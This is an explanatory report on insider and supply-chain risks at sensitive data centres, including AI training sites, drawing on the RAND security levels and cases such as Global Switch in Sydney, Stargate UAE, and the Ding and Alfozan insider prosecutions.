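# Insider and supply-chain access to sensitive data centres

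## Who has access to a data centre and what they can do with it

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses computers and the electricity, cooling and network links that keep them running. Payment systems, government records and most websites depend on data centres, and the largest new ones train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The owner is seldom the only party able to affect the machines. An operating company runs the site, contractors repair it, manufacturers supply the equipment and send updates for it, and administrators hold passwords that may let them log in from another continent. Some of these people can copy what is stored on the computers, and others can change it or shut the computers down.

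Most of the resulting dangers come from insiders or supply-chain compromises. An *insider* is a person with authorised access who misuses it, whether by choice or under coercion, or who causes harm by mistake. A *supply-chain compromise* is tampering with hardware, software or a service before or while a supplier delivers it. The two can overlap, as when a manufacturer's engineer knowingly fits a doctored part. The definition of an insider includes mistakes because they can cause serious disruption. In 2025, workers who by every public account meant no harm set off a ten-hour stoppage at one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges.

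### The parts of the facility

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing side of an AI data centre into four zones: computing, storage, access and management.

The computing zone contains racks of servers fitted with accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of AI, often graphics processing units (GPUs). Fast links join the accelerators within each rack and the racks to one another, so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one model as a single machine. This coupling also makes failures more disruptive. Hardware at this scale fails daily, sometimes hourly, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that one failed server can set off a cascade that halts a training run of several weeks.

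The storage zone holds training data, finished models and checkpoints, which are snapshots that engineers save during training so that a run can resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. Staff who manage the backups may therefore hold much the same thing as staff who manage the model itself. The access zone connects the data centre to the outside world. Users and administrators log in there, and it takes in new data and requests to AI models and sends out the answers.

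Administrators in the management zone configure servers, schedule jobs and watch for faults. They control servers, power and cooling over a separate *management network*. Each server's main board has a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small processor that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when its operating system is off. They can use it to cut the server's power, change how it starts, or replace its *firmware*, the software stored in a device that runs beneath the operating system. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove altered firmware. Remote control saves administrators from restarting thousands of machines by hand, but it also creates a risk. Researchers have found flaws in BMCs themselves, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise of this management layer can spread across a whole cluster.

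The four zones do not include power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson leave the systems that run them, which engineers call operational technology, to a separate effort, along with the building, the personnel and most of the supply chain. That is a sensible way to divide the work of writing guidelines, but a reader who took the four zones for the whole facility would overlook the people who can shut it down by mishandling the cooling.

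### The parties

A campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI shows how many companies one site can involve. The builder, Crusoe, secured the 900-acre site through a ground lease with another developer, Lancium, and formed a joint venture with the investors Blue Owl and Primary Digital, according to the property news outlet Bisnow. Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure but has no further role as developer, Robb reported in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). Baxtel, a directory of data centres, lists eight buildings that Crusoe leases to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Oracle committed about $40 billion to Nvidia chips, TechSpot reported. The research group Epoch AI put the campus in July 2026 at 824 megawatts of power for computing and the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 accelerators, at a cost of $31.2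 billion.

An *operator* is the organisation that runs a facility day to day, and it may be neither the owner nor the customer. A *tenant* is a customer whose equipment or computing jobs the facility houses. At Abilene, Oracle is both a tenant in Crusoe's buildings and the operator of the computers that OpenAI uses. Meta (2025) describes a different arrangement for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which is financed through a joint venture. Funds managed by Blue Owl took 80% of the venture and Meta took 20%, but Meta manages the construction and the property and agreed to lease every facility on the campus.

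The operator's employees guard the doors, maintain the cooling systems, replace failed parts and administer the servers. Contractors build and service much of the same equipment. The makers of chips, servers and chillers may keep a connection to their products long after delivery to supply updates. Any of these people may hold a *privileged credential*, meaning a password, key or token that gives administrator powers. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents, programs that act on their own within a network, as possible insiders.

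These parties have reason not to trust one another automatically. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way dilemma in which users want their data kept private, the owner of an AI model wants its weights safe from sabotage, and the operator has to protect the facility from malicious code that a tenant might run. Tenants can also threaten each other, for instance by straining the power or cooling they share. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its analysis to sites with one tenant and one owner, reasoning that every further arrangement multiplies the security problem. Abilene falls outside that simpler case because it has a chain of leases.

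### Reading, altering and stopping

Control over a data centre consists of the power to read what its machines hold, to alter it, and to stop the machines. A party can have one of these powers without the others. Security engineers call the corresponding protections confidentiality, integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force of AI developers, data-centre companies and government specialists, sets all three as objectives.

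Customers of a shared data centre may use the same accelerator one after another. Guo and Tomlinson note that if the operator does not properly clear the chip's memory in between, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data. That customer can read part of a job that has already ended, but cannot change or interrupt it.

A supplier of training data can affect a model without entering the data centre. Good data is scarce and training is expensive, so developers often build on data sets and models from third parties. A supplier who poisons a data set, by planting or corrupting examples in it, can skew what the model learns. Poisoning the data does not let the supplier see the finished model or shut anything down.

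People who never touch a computer can stop a data centre's services. In late November 2025, staff and contractors at a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, failed to follow the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, Energy Connects reported in *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system overloaded, and the first attempts at repair made the problem worse. CME Group, the exchange company that is the site's tenant, had to halt trading for more than ten hours in markets ranging from gold to interest rates. The facility never lost power, and neither CME nor CyrusOne, the operator, reported any theft or alteration of data.

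Aurora also shows that a company can hold such power without owning the building. CyrusOne is owned by the investment firms KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners, according to a Bloomberg account reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). It had handed facilities work at roughly 50 of its North American data centres to an outside company, Jones Lang LaSalle. CME had sold the building to CyrusOne in 2016 and leased it back. The exchange had a backup site near New York but chose not to switch to it because, based on the information it had, it expected the outage to be brief. The length of a stoppage can therefore depend on what the operator is able to tell the tenant, as well as on the fault.

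Some positions include more than one of these powers. An administrator with access to BMCs can stop servers and alter their firmware, and altered firmware may also give access to the data. The three kinds of harm also differ in how easily they are detected. A stopped exchange is noticed within minutes. A copied file stays where it was, so its owner may learn of the theft late or never. Alteration is even harder to recognise, because defective chips sometimes return wrong results without any attack (known as silent data corruption), and careful sabotage could pass for an ordinary defect.

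### What makes a site sensitive

Most data centres hold something private, but a few hold things whose loss would matter well beyond the company concerned. For AI developers, the clearest example is *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights attract thieves because they condense the computing power, data and research that went into training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only its architecture, which is easier to steal or infer, and enough computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief can then use the model without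 the original developer's restrictions or monitoring. There is no point in guarding weights that the developer has published, because anyone can already get a copy.

Developers also guard the techniques behind their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that a valuable technique may be compact enough to pass on in a short conversation. An employee can memorise a technique and leave with it, whereas the weights of a leading model fill terabytes and have to leave over a network or on a physical device, and a defender can monitor both.

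A data centre that holds classified data is sensitive whatever machines it uses. Governments restrict this information because its disclosure could damage national security, but the server that holds it may be the same product that a retailer uses for its accounts. AI is becoming more comparable to classified data. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, adapt US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence to cover the most capable AI models and their associated secrets.

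Some data centres run computing that others depend on. The Aurora site handles trillions of dollars of trades a day, and the power to stop its computing may be the most dangerous of the three. Leading AI companies could become like the exchange in this respect. Thiergart and colleagues' main case is a company close to automating its own AI research, whose models are valuable because they do that research inside the company. A rival state would then have a reason to steal the models or, if it couldn't, to keep them from working.

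### Attackers and security levels

The protection a site needs depends on who wants to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind an operation. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which category of attacker a system at each level should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept these attacker definitions in 2026.

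| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months, up to $1 million for the outside group | Major infrastructure for the group; significant access for the insider | SL3 |
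| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people with varied skills | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Several years, up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades | SL5 |

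RAND says that systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, or most of them, but for SL5, the top level, it asks only that one could "plausibly" claim this. The $1 billion budget for an OC5 operation is about 3% of Epoch AI's cost figure for Abilene, and it excludes what the state has already spent on tools, training and access.

The table groups insiders with criminal gangs. A disgruntled engineer has little in common with a gang, but RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar level of investment, though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, SL2 does not cover insiders at all, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Each category also includes the capacities of those below it, so an OC5 attacker can do whatever a well-placed insider can.

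A second limit is that RAND built the scale around the theft of weights, so it covers only one of the three powers, reading. Its study left out altering (integrity) and stopping (availability). A high security level in the original sense is therefore weak evidence that a site could withstand sabotage of its cooling. Thiergart and colleagues widen SL5 to cover altering and stopping as well, so two people who both say "SL5" may mean different protections.

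An attacker with 1,000 people would combine insiders, suppliers and network intrusion rather than pick the best of them, partly because each provides something the others lack. Insiders know the site and have a reason to be there, but they can usually reach only what their job requires. A supplier's equipment enters with the operator's approval, though the supplier may not know how the operator will use it. Network intruders have technical skill and can work from abroad, but the most important systems may not be connected to any network they can reach. RAND counted 38 methods of attack on model weights in nine groups, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real campaign to combine several from different groups, in sequence or at the same time.

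Trying several routes also improves an attacker's odds. If, for illustration, three independent attempts each had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Real attempts are not fully independent, since the discovery of one may alert the defender to the rest, but a large organisation has the resources to keep several going. Spending on defending one route therefore does not make up for neglecting another, as RAND stressed. A site with excellent network security is still exposed to a bribed administrator, for example.

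The evidence is mostly expert judgement, supported by public incidents. RAND interviewed 32 specialists, who broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk but agreed much less about supply chains, physical access and the reach of the most capable states. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND argued that public cases understate the danger because most advanced state operations never come to light. This is plausible, and several interviewees with national-security backgrounds said the same, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

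Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who judged software supply-chain attacks feasible for attackers at every level, even amateurs, because so much AI development relies on freely available code. The experts thought tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary physical access and relationships with manufacturers. The study concerned the theft of techniques, so its scores do not carry over exactly to weights or sabotage, but the obstacles to tampering with a chip are the same whatever the attacker's aim.

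## Property ownership compared with operational control

A state that wants influence over a data centre can also try to buy it, or the company that owns it. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), describes growing concern in the US government that foreign entities may access sensitive information through "ownership interests, operational relationships, or infrastructure dependencies". Ownership, a set of legal rights over property, is separate from operational control, the practical ability to direct what happens to the machines.

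### What an owner can do

An owner's most useful right is probably the right to choose who operates the site, though the owner may give up that choice in a lease. The operator then picks the maintenance contractors and tells the guards whom to admit. For example, CyrusOne, which is owned by investment firms, chose the people who drained the cooling towers in Aurora.

A landlord can also decline to renew a lease, end it if the tenant breaks the terms, or, at the extreme, shut off the power and cooling. Contracts limit these actions, and a landlord that cut off a paying tenant could expect a lawsuit, but the lawsuit would not bring the computers back online.

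Finally, an owner may have to obey a court or government that the tenant has never dealt with. How much this helps the authorities depends on what the owner can do. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control" even if the provider stores it abroad. A cloud company that runs its customers' servers may have a lot of data to hand over, while a landlord without keys to the tenant's cages has almost none, although it could still obey an order to turn off the electricity.

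Owning a data centre does not automatically give the owner a login to its systems. Shareholders are even further removed from access, because they elect a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers instruct the staff. Someone at any of these steps might refuse an improper order or report it.

The comparison below assumes that the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, while the tenant brings its own servers, encrypts its disks and employs its own administrators. The scores are judgements about what each position normally allows, and a different contract would change them.

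| Party | Reading | Altering | Stopping | Speed | Visibility to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, using only the rights of ownership | Low: no login or encryption keys | Low: someone else has to act | High: lease, power and cooling | Months or years through leases and appointments; hours if staff obey a direct order | High: contracts, company filings and witnesses |
| Facility staff | Low to medium: close to the machines, but the disks are encrypted | Medium: can touch cables and equipment | High | Minutes to hours | Medium: an outage is obvious, but sabotage may look like a mistake |
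| Maintenance contractors | Low to medium: depends on what they service | Medium to high for that equipment | High for that equipment | Hours, once they have a reason to visit or connect | Low to medium: their presence is normal |
| Firmware suppliers | Medium to high | High: their code runs beneath the operating system | High, possibly on many machines at once | Slow until the operator installs an update, then immediate | Low |
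| Holders of privileged credentials | High | High | High | Minutes | Low to medium: depends on logs they cannot edit |

The only harm for which the owner scores high in the table is stopping operations. Holders of privileged credentials score just as high for this, and they can also read and alter far more than an owner can, usually within minutes. The owner's scores would rise sharply if the same company also supplied or administered the servers, as a cloud provider does. They would also rise if the owner placed someone in one of the other roles in the table, and most of the argument about ownership is about how easily it could do so.

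### Global Switch and the Australian Department of Defence

Australia's Department of Defence had to decide how much ownership mattered when its data-centre landlord changed hands. In 2010 Defence signed a ten-year lease with Global Switch, a London-based company with two data centres in the Sydney suburb of Ultimo. The New Daily's *Defence files to be moved out of data hub after Chinese buy-in* reports that the lease was part of a government plan to save A$1 billion over 15 years by consolidating files in private facilities. Approved sites had to show that they could hold material classified up to Secret, while Top Secret files stayed out of private facilities.

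In December 2016 Global Switch's parent, Aldersgate Investments, sold 49% of the company to a Chinese consortium, Elegant Jubilee, for A$4 billion. Li Qiang, the investor who assembled the consortium, owned shares in a leading Chinese data-centre company. Chinese investors raised their stake to almost full ownership in 2019, as iTnews reported in *Defence vacates Global Switch a year ahead of lease expiry*.

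The Australian government allowed the sale, with conditions set through its Foreign Investment Review Board, which screens foreign purchases. The Australian business had to operate as a separate, strictly ring-fenced company. According to Allens (2024), the law firm that advised Global Switch when it eventually sold that business, Global Switch kept the economic benefit while its former owner kept the legal title. The Chinese shareholders could therefore profit from the Sydney buildings without legally owning them.

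Damon Reid, Global Switch's director for Asia-Pacific, described the company as essentially a technical real-estate business that provided no IT services and had no access to customer data. Customers leased space and installed their own servers in their own locked cages. ARN reported that Reid also said the company restricted its shareholders' physical access to the data centre.

The Australian Department of Defence (2021) described the risk in much the same way, saying in February 2021 that its data at Ultimo "remains under full operational control of the Australian Government". It listed guards, cameras, alarms, round-the-clock monitoring by its own security operations centre and a secure external gateway. It also said that foreign-investment conditions can restrict non-citizens' involvement or require security vetting, but did not say which applied to Global Switch. Officials checked the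 company's compliance continuously, and the Treasurer could intervene if it broke the conditions.

Defence still planned to leave. The New Daily reported in 2017 that the department would move its secret files back into a government-owned hub when the lease ended in 2020, at a cost of up to A$200 million. *China-linked investors offload Sydney data centre for $2b* (How) reports that the government gave its agencies until September 2020 to leave and that several missed the deadline. Defence removed its most sensitive data in May 2020, had difficulty moving the rest, and extended its lease that October. The tax office did not finish leaving until August 2023. Defence finished by June 2024, over a year before its A$60.4 million lease was due to expire. It had moved the data to an Australian-owned data centre instead of the government-owned one originally planned. Four months later, Global Switch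 (2024) announced the sale of its Australian business to HMC Capital, an Australian asset manager, for A$2.12 billion.

The spending may look like a waste of money. The Chinese shareholders had no legal title to the Australian business and, according to the landlord, no access to the rooms. Defence owned the servers, monitored the network and said publicly that it had full control. Public accounts of the case contain no theft, tampering or shutdown by the owners, and the problem ended when the landlord sold the business.

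The case for leaving rests on what the owners might have done later. Their stake rose from 49% to nearly 100% in about three years, so a judgement that was sound in 2016 could have been out of date by 2019. Moving took about seven years from the decision to the last server, too long for a tenant to wait until its landlord became hostile before starting. Defence also needed the landlord's consent to extend the lease in October 2020, when it was already trying to leave. Nothing suggests that Global Switch exploited this, but a landlord in that position could have asked for a higher price or, in a military crisis, made a more damaging demand.

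Peter Jennings, then head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, worried that a state already good at hacking gains a further advantage when it also has companies that give it access to hardware and software. In a speech to parliament, Andrew Hastie, the assistant defence minister, repeated the assurance of full control but added that he would never have allowed the arrangement if the decision had been his years earlier (Hastie, 2021).

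If a sudden loss of the site would have cost Defence, for illustration, A$2 billion in emergency replacements and disrupted operations, then paying A$200 million to avoid it breaks even at a 10% chance of loss and looks like a bad deal at 1%. The A$200 million also overstates the extra cost of acting on the concern, since it was an upper estimate and Defence would have had to pay for a renewal or a move in 2020 anyway. The decision was therefore probably defensible for systems that Defence could not do without in a confrontation with China. It is harder to defend for encrypted files whose only risk was copying, because the landlord was badly placed to copy them. The order of the moves is consistent with this, as the most sensitive data left first and the rest stayed with the same landlord for up to four more years.

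### Stargate UAE

Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE cluster deliberately separates the roles of builder and operator. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), an official Emirati announcement on mohamedbinzayed.ae, says the AI company G42 will build the one-gigawatt cluster and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The cluster is the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times ran as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The builder and the host state are therefore nearly the same party, and the US government's main concern has been that China might obtain the chips or use them remotely.

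At first, Washington presented American operation of data centres as the safeguard. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a data centre abroad with advanced chips would be authorised only if it worked with US-approved operators and cloud companies, The National (2025) reported. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said the campus's computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and promised stronger checks on customers' identities. In October 2025 the US cleared chip exports to the UAE only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

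The following month the US government let G42 itself buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The approval was conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to monitor compliance. The government did not publish the requirements, and in January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, was still urging it to do so.

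Most of the public information comes from the Emirati side. G42 describes a "Regulated Technology Environment" with physical and digital access controls, personnel screening and continuous monitoring, aligned with US cybersecurity standards. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that G42 is also testing a system that cryptographically tracks every job on its clusters and shows US partners in real time who is using American chips. This would address remote use of the chips, which a guard at the gate would not see. But Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, called the arrangement voluntary. A voluntary measure is weaker than a licence condition because G42 could presumably withdraw it without breaking the law.

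BIS changed the terms again in July 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). OpenAI, Oracle and six other American companies may now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence, and their approval has no end date. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 may do the same only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must either be "U.S. companies" or apply to keep their status. BIS did not define the phrase, as Morgan Lewis pointed out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

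*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) argued that this gave away too much. The earlier security conditions and the limits on remote access from China were part of export licences, so they lapse where no licence is needed. The US government also loses some of its visibility and legal authority over the protection of model weights. This seems right, and any safeguard that exists only as a permit condition has the same weakness. But the article goes a little far in calling G42's access "near-unfettered". Every end user still needs approval for licence-free delivery, BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply, and the authorisation has an expiry date.

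The rule also shifts the focus from who operates the machines to who owns the company that receives them. G42 already had large American investors. After G42 removed Huawei's equipment, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, took a board seat and obtained audit rights. These arrangements did not secure permanent access, and G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). G42 declined to comment on the talks.

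American shareholders would give Washington more authority over G42's managers, but the land, the power grid and the police would remain Emirati, and the UAE could still order any company on its territory to stop work. The official phrase "operated by OpenAI and Oracle" might mean that those companies employ everyone from the administrators to the cooling technicians, or only that they run the software on machines that G42's employees maintain. In the second case, G42 would have staff in several rows of the table.

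Operators may also have to accept decisions about where facilities are built. After Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, Emirati officials began revising the plan and now expect to spread the later phases across the country, with some facilities underground, according to Reuters' sources. G42 maintained that work was progressing as planned. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. The split between Emirati builder and American operators has therefore not yet been tested by a normal year of operation or by a dispute.

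### Legal tools that separate the two

Governments have several ways to let a foreigner own a company while keeping that owner away from what the company protects. The US has a graded set of them for companies that hold classified contracts. Officials first ask whether a company is under *foreign ownership, control or influence* (FOCI), which means that a foreign party has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This power counts even if the foreign party doesn't use it, which settles the Global Switch question in favour of caution.

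The remedy depends on how much power the foreign party has:

- A *board resolution* is normally enough when the foreign investor cannot appoint a director. The board formally records the investor's stake and excludes the investor from classified information.
- A *security control agreement* applies when the investor may appoint a director but does not control the company. It adds outside directors, who are US citizens with security clearances, to oversee security.
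- A *special security agreement* covers a company that a foreign owner does control. The owner keeps a voice on the board, and in return the company may need a special government determination before it can see the most sensitive categories of information.
- A *proxy agreement* or *voting trust* goes furthest. Cleared US citizens, whom the government approves, vote the owner's shares and run the company independently. Under a voting trust they also take legal title to the shares.

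A proxy agreement can still leave the owner a say over selling the company's main assets, mortgaging them, merging the company, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy. These are sensible protections for the owner's investment, but several of them are also ways to close a data centre. A proxy agreement is therefore much better at preventing the owner from reading or altering data than at preventing it from shutting the data centre down, although closing a company is slow and public enough that customers should have time to react.

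Australia applied the lesson of Ultimo in its Hosting Certification Framework, which has two tiers for private providers, as iTnews described in *Transport for NSW exits Global Switch data centre*. A "certified strategic" provider lets the government specify conditions on ownership and control. A "certified assured" provider offers safeguards in case its ownership or operations change. Since July 2022, federal agencies have had to use a provider from one of these tiers for sensitive data and for systems at the "protected" classification. The assured tier addresses the problem Defence had in 2016, when its landlord's shareholders changed during the lease.

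France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, limits non-EU ownership of cloud providers certified under its SecNumCloud scheme. Under version 3.2 (2022), companies based outside the EU may each hold no more than 24% of a provider's capital and votes, and no more than 39% together. The consortium's initial 49% stake in Global Switch would have exceeded both limits. Ownership limits are clear and easy to check, but they do little to address reliance on foreign technology. S3NS, a French company controlled by the defence group Thales, sells cloud services built on Google's software, so its customers still depend on an American supplier for updates.

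The European Commission tried to cover both ownership and operational control in its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, written to judge bids for its own cloud purchases. The framework grades providers on eight objectives, from 0 (no sovereignty) to 4 (full control within the EU). Buyers can set a minimum grade for each objective and then rank the bidders that pass by a weighted score. Ownership falls mainly under "strategic sovereignty", which carries 15% of the weight. Operational sovereignty also carries 15%, and the supply chain carries 20%, more than any other objective. The weighted score lets a provider offset foreign ownership with, say, good data handling, so protection depends mostly on the minimum grades.

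US regulators have also combined tests of ownership and operational control. In early 2025 BIS proposed to trust large overseas data centres only if they met physical, cyber and personnel security standards and their parent companies had no ties to certain foreign militaries or intelligence services. The government stopped enforcing the wider rule within months, but the criteria included separate requirements for ownership and site security, which seems correct.

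### Owners choose the people

This separation is arguably superficial. Every other row in the table is a job, and somebody hires for it. An owner who can replace the operator can, over time, influence who maintains the chillers, which suppliers send firmware and how much the site spends on guards. Unlike an insider, an owner can do these things legally and openly, and cannot be dismissed. Global Switch announced a strategic partnership with Huawei in April 2017, four months after the Chinese purchase and five years after Australia had barred Huawei from tendering for its national broadband network. There is no public evidence that the new shareholders asked for the partnership, and the Australian arm was already ring-fenced, but owners are entitled to make this kind of decision.

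Even so, an owner has to work through the people it chooses, which takes time and leaves traces. The Chinese shareholders would have had to get their candidates into a ring-fenced company while Australian officials monitored it, and those candidates would then have faced Defence's locked cages and security monitoring. A bribed administrator could skip these steps. A trusted owner does not protect against such a person, so a government that vets only the shareholders does not address the most dangerous rows of the table. The owner's advantage is greatest where it also employs the administrators, as a cloud provider does, or where the tenant would need years to move out.

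## Operational staff

A bribed administrator is only one kind of insider, and a measure that stops one kind may not stop another. Background checks, for example, do not prevent an honest technician from draining the wrong pipe by mistake.

### Kinds of insider

A *recruited* insider starts out honest, and an outsider later wins them over, often with money. The US Justice Department alleges that two Chinese nationals tried to recruit American service members, in a scheme that paid sources through dead drops (hidden places for leaving cash or messages). A *coerced* insider helps because of a threat, perhaps against relatives in a country that the outsider controls. A background check is unlikely to identify this person, because there may be nothing to find before the threat is made.

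A *planted* insider takes the job to misuse it. North Korea has placed many IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under false identities, mostly to earn money for its government. Pre-hire checks work best against planted insiders, since a false identity has to pass them.

A *disgruntled* insider acts on a personal grievance and may want people to notice the damage. A *careless* insider, like the cooling staff in Aurora, intends no damage. People can move between these categories. Someone with a grievance is easier to recruit, and someone who has hidden a serious mistake is easier to blackmail.

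### What each job allows

The scores below are judgements about an ordinary site with encrypted disks and no special hardware to keep administrators away from the data.

| Job | Reading | Altering | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician, who replaces disks, cables and boards | Low | Medium: can swap a part or connect a device | High for the racks or cooling equipment they work on |
| Guard | Low, but can admit someone else | Low, but can admit someone else | Medium: can often reach the power and cooling rooms |
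| Systems administrator | High | High | High, across many machines at once |
| Security staff, who run the cameras, door badges and logs | Medium: see much of what colleagues do | Medium: can change access lists and records | Medium: can lock out people and accounts |

A guard who lets in an intruder at night gives that intruder roughly the powers of a technician, even though the guard's own powers seem modest. Security staff can also erase the evidence of what somebody else did. If a company watches its administrators closely but lets one small team keep the logs, run the cameras and issue the badges, it has mostly shifted the insider risk from the administrators to that team.

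### Two cases at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages about the company's AI data centres between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's custom chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding uploaded the files to a personal account on Google's cloud service. Over the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began setting up another. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

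In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. His lawyers had argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets (Bloomberg Government, *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, 2026). In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. The evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

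Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

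Ding's case concerns only the power to read. He took designs, which could help a competitor build a similar data centre, and the charges did not involve model weights or any attempt to alter or stop Google's machines. He also fits none of the five categories well. A start-up courted him, but the judge read the evidence as showing that he was mainly in business for himself. A check for foreign agents might well have cleared him, but a rule requiring him to disclose outside jobs would have addressed the problem more directly.

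The duration of Ding's theft is more worrying than its method. He copied files for about 11 months and then kept his job for another eight. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a feeble theft could last that long, Google's monitoring in 2022 and 2023 would probably not have stopped a careful one. The case is weaker evidence of how good Google's defences are today.

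The second case has not reached trial. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer on OpenAI's product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near it about six times that month. He was not authorised to use the room. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which the FBI says filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

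Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage. In October they cited his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and a judge held him as a flight risk (Al-Monitor, *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, 2026).

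The same judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond in November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence says prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

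OpenAI has said it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. Even a conviction would therefore be evidence about offices rather than data centres. Offices still matter because people discuss valuable techniques there. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires soundproof walls around its most protected areas, but these don't stop a recorder inside the room, so a company also has to control who goes in and what they carry.

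### What studies of insiders found

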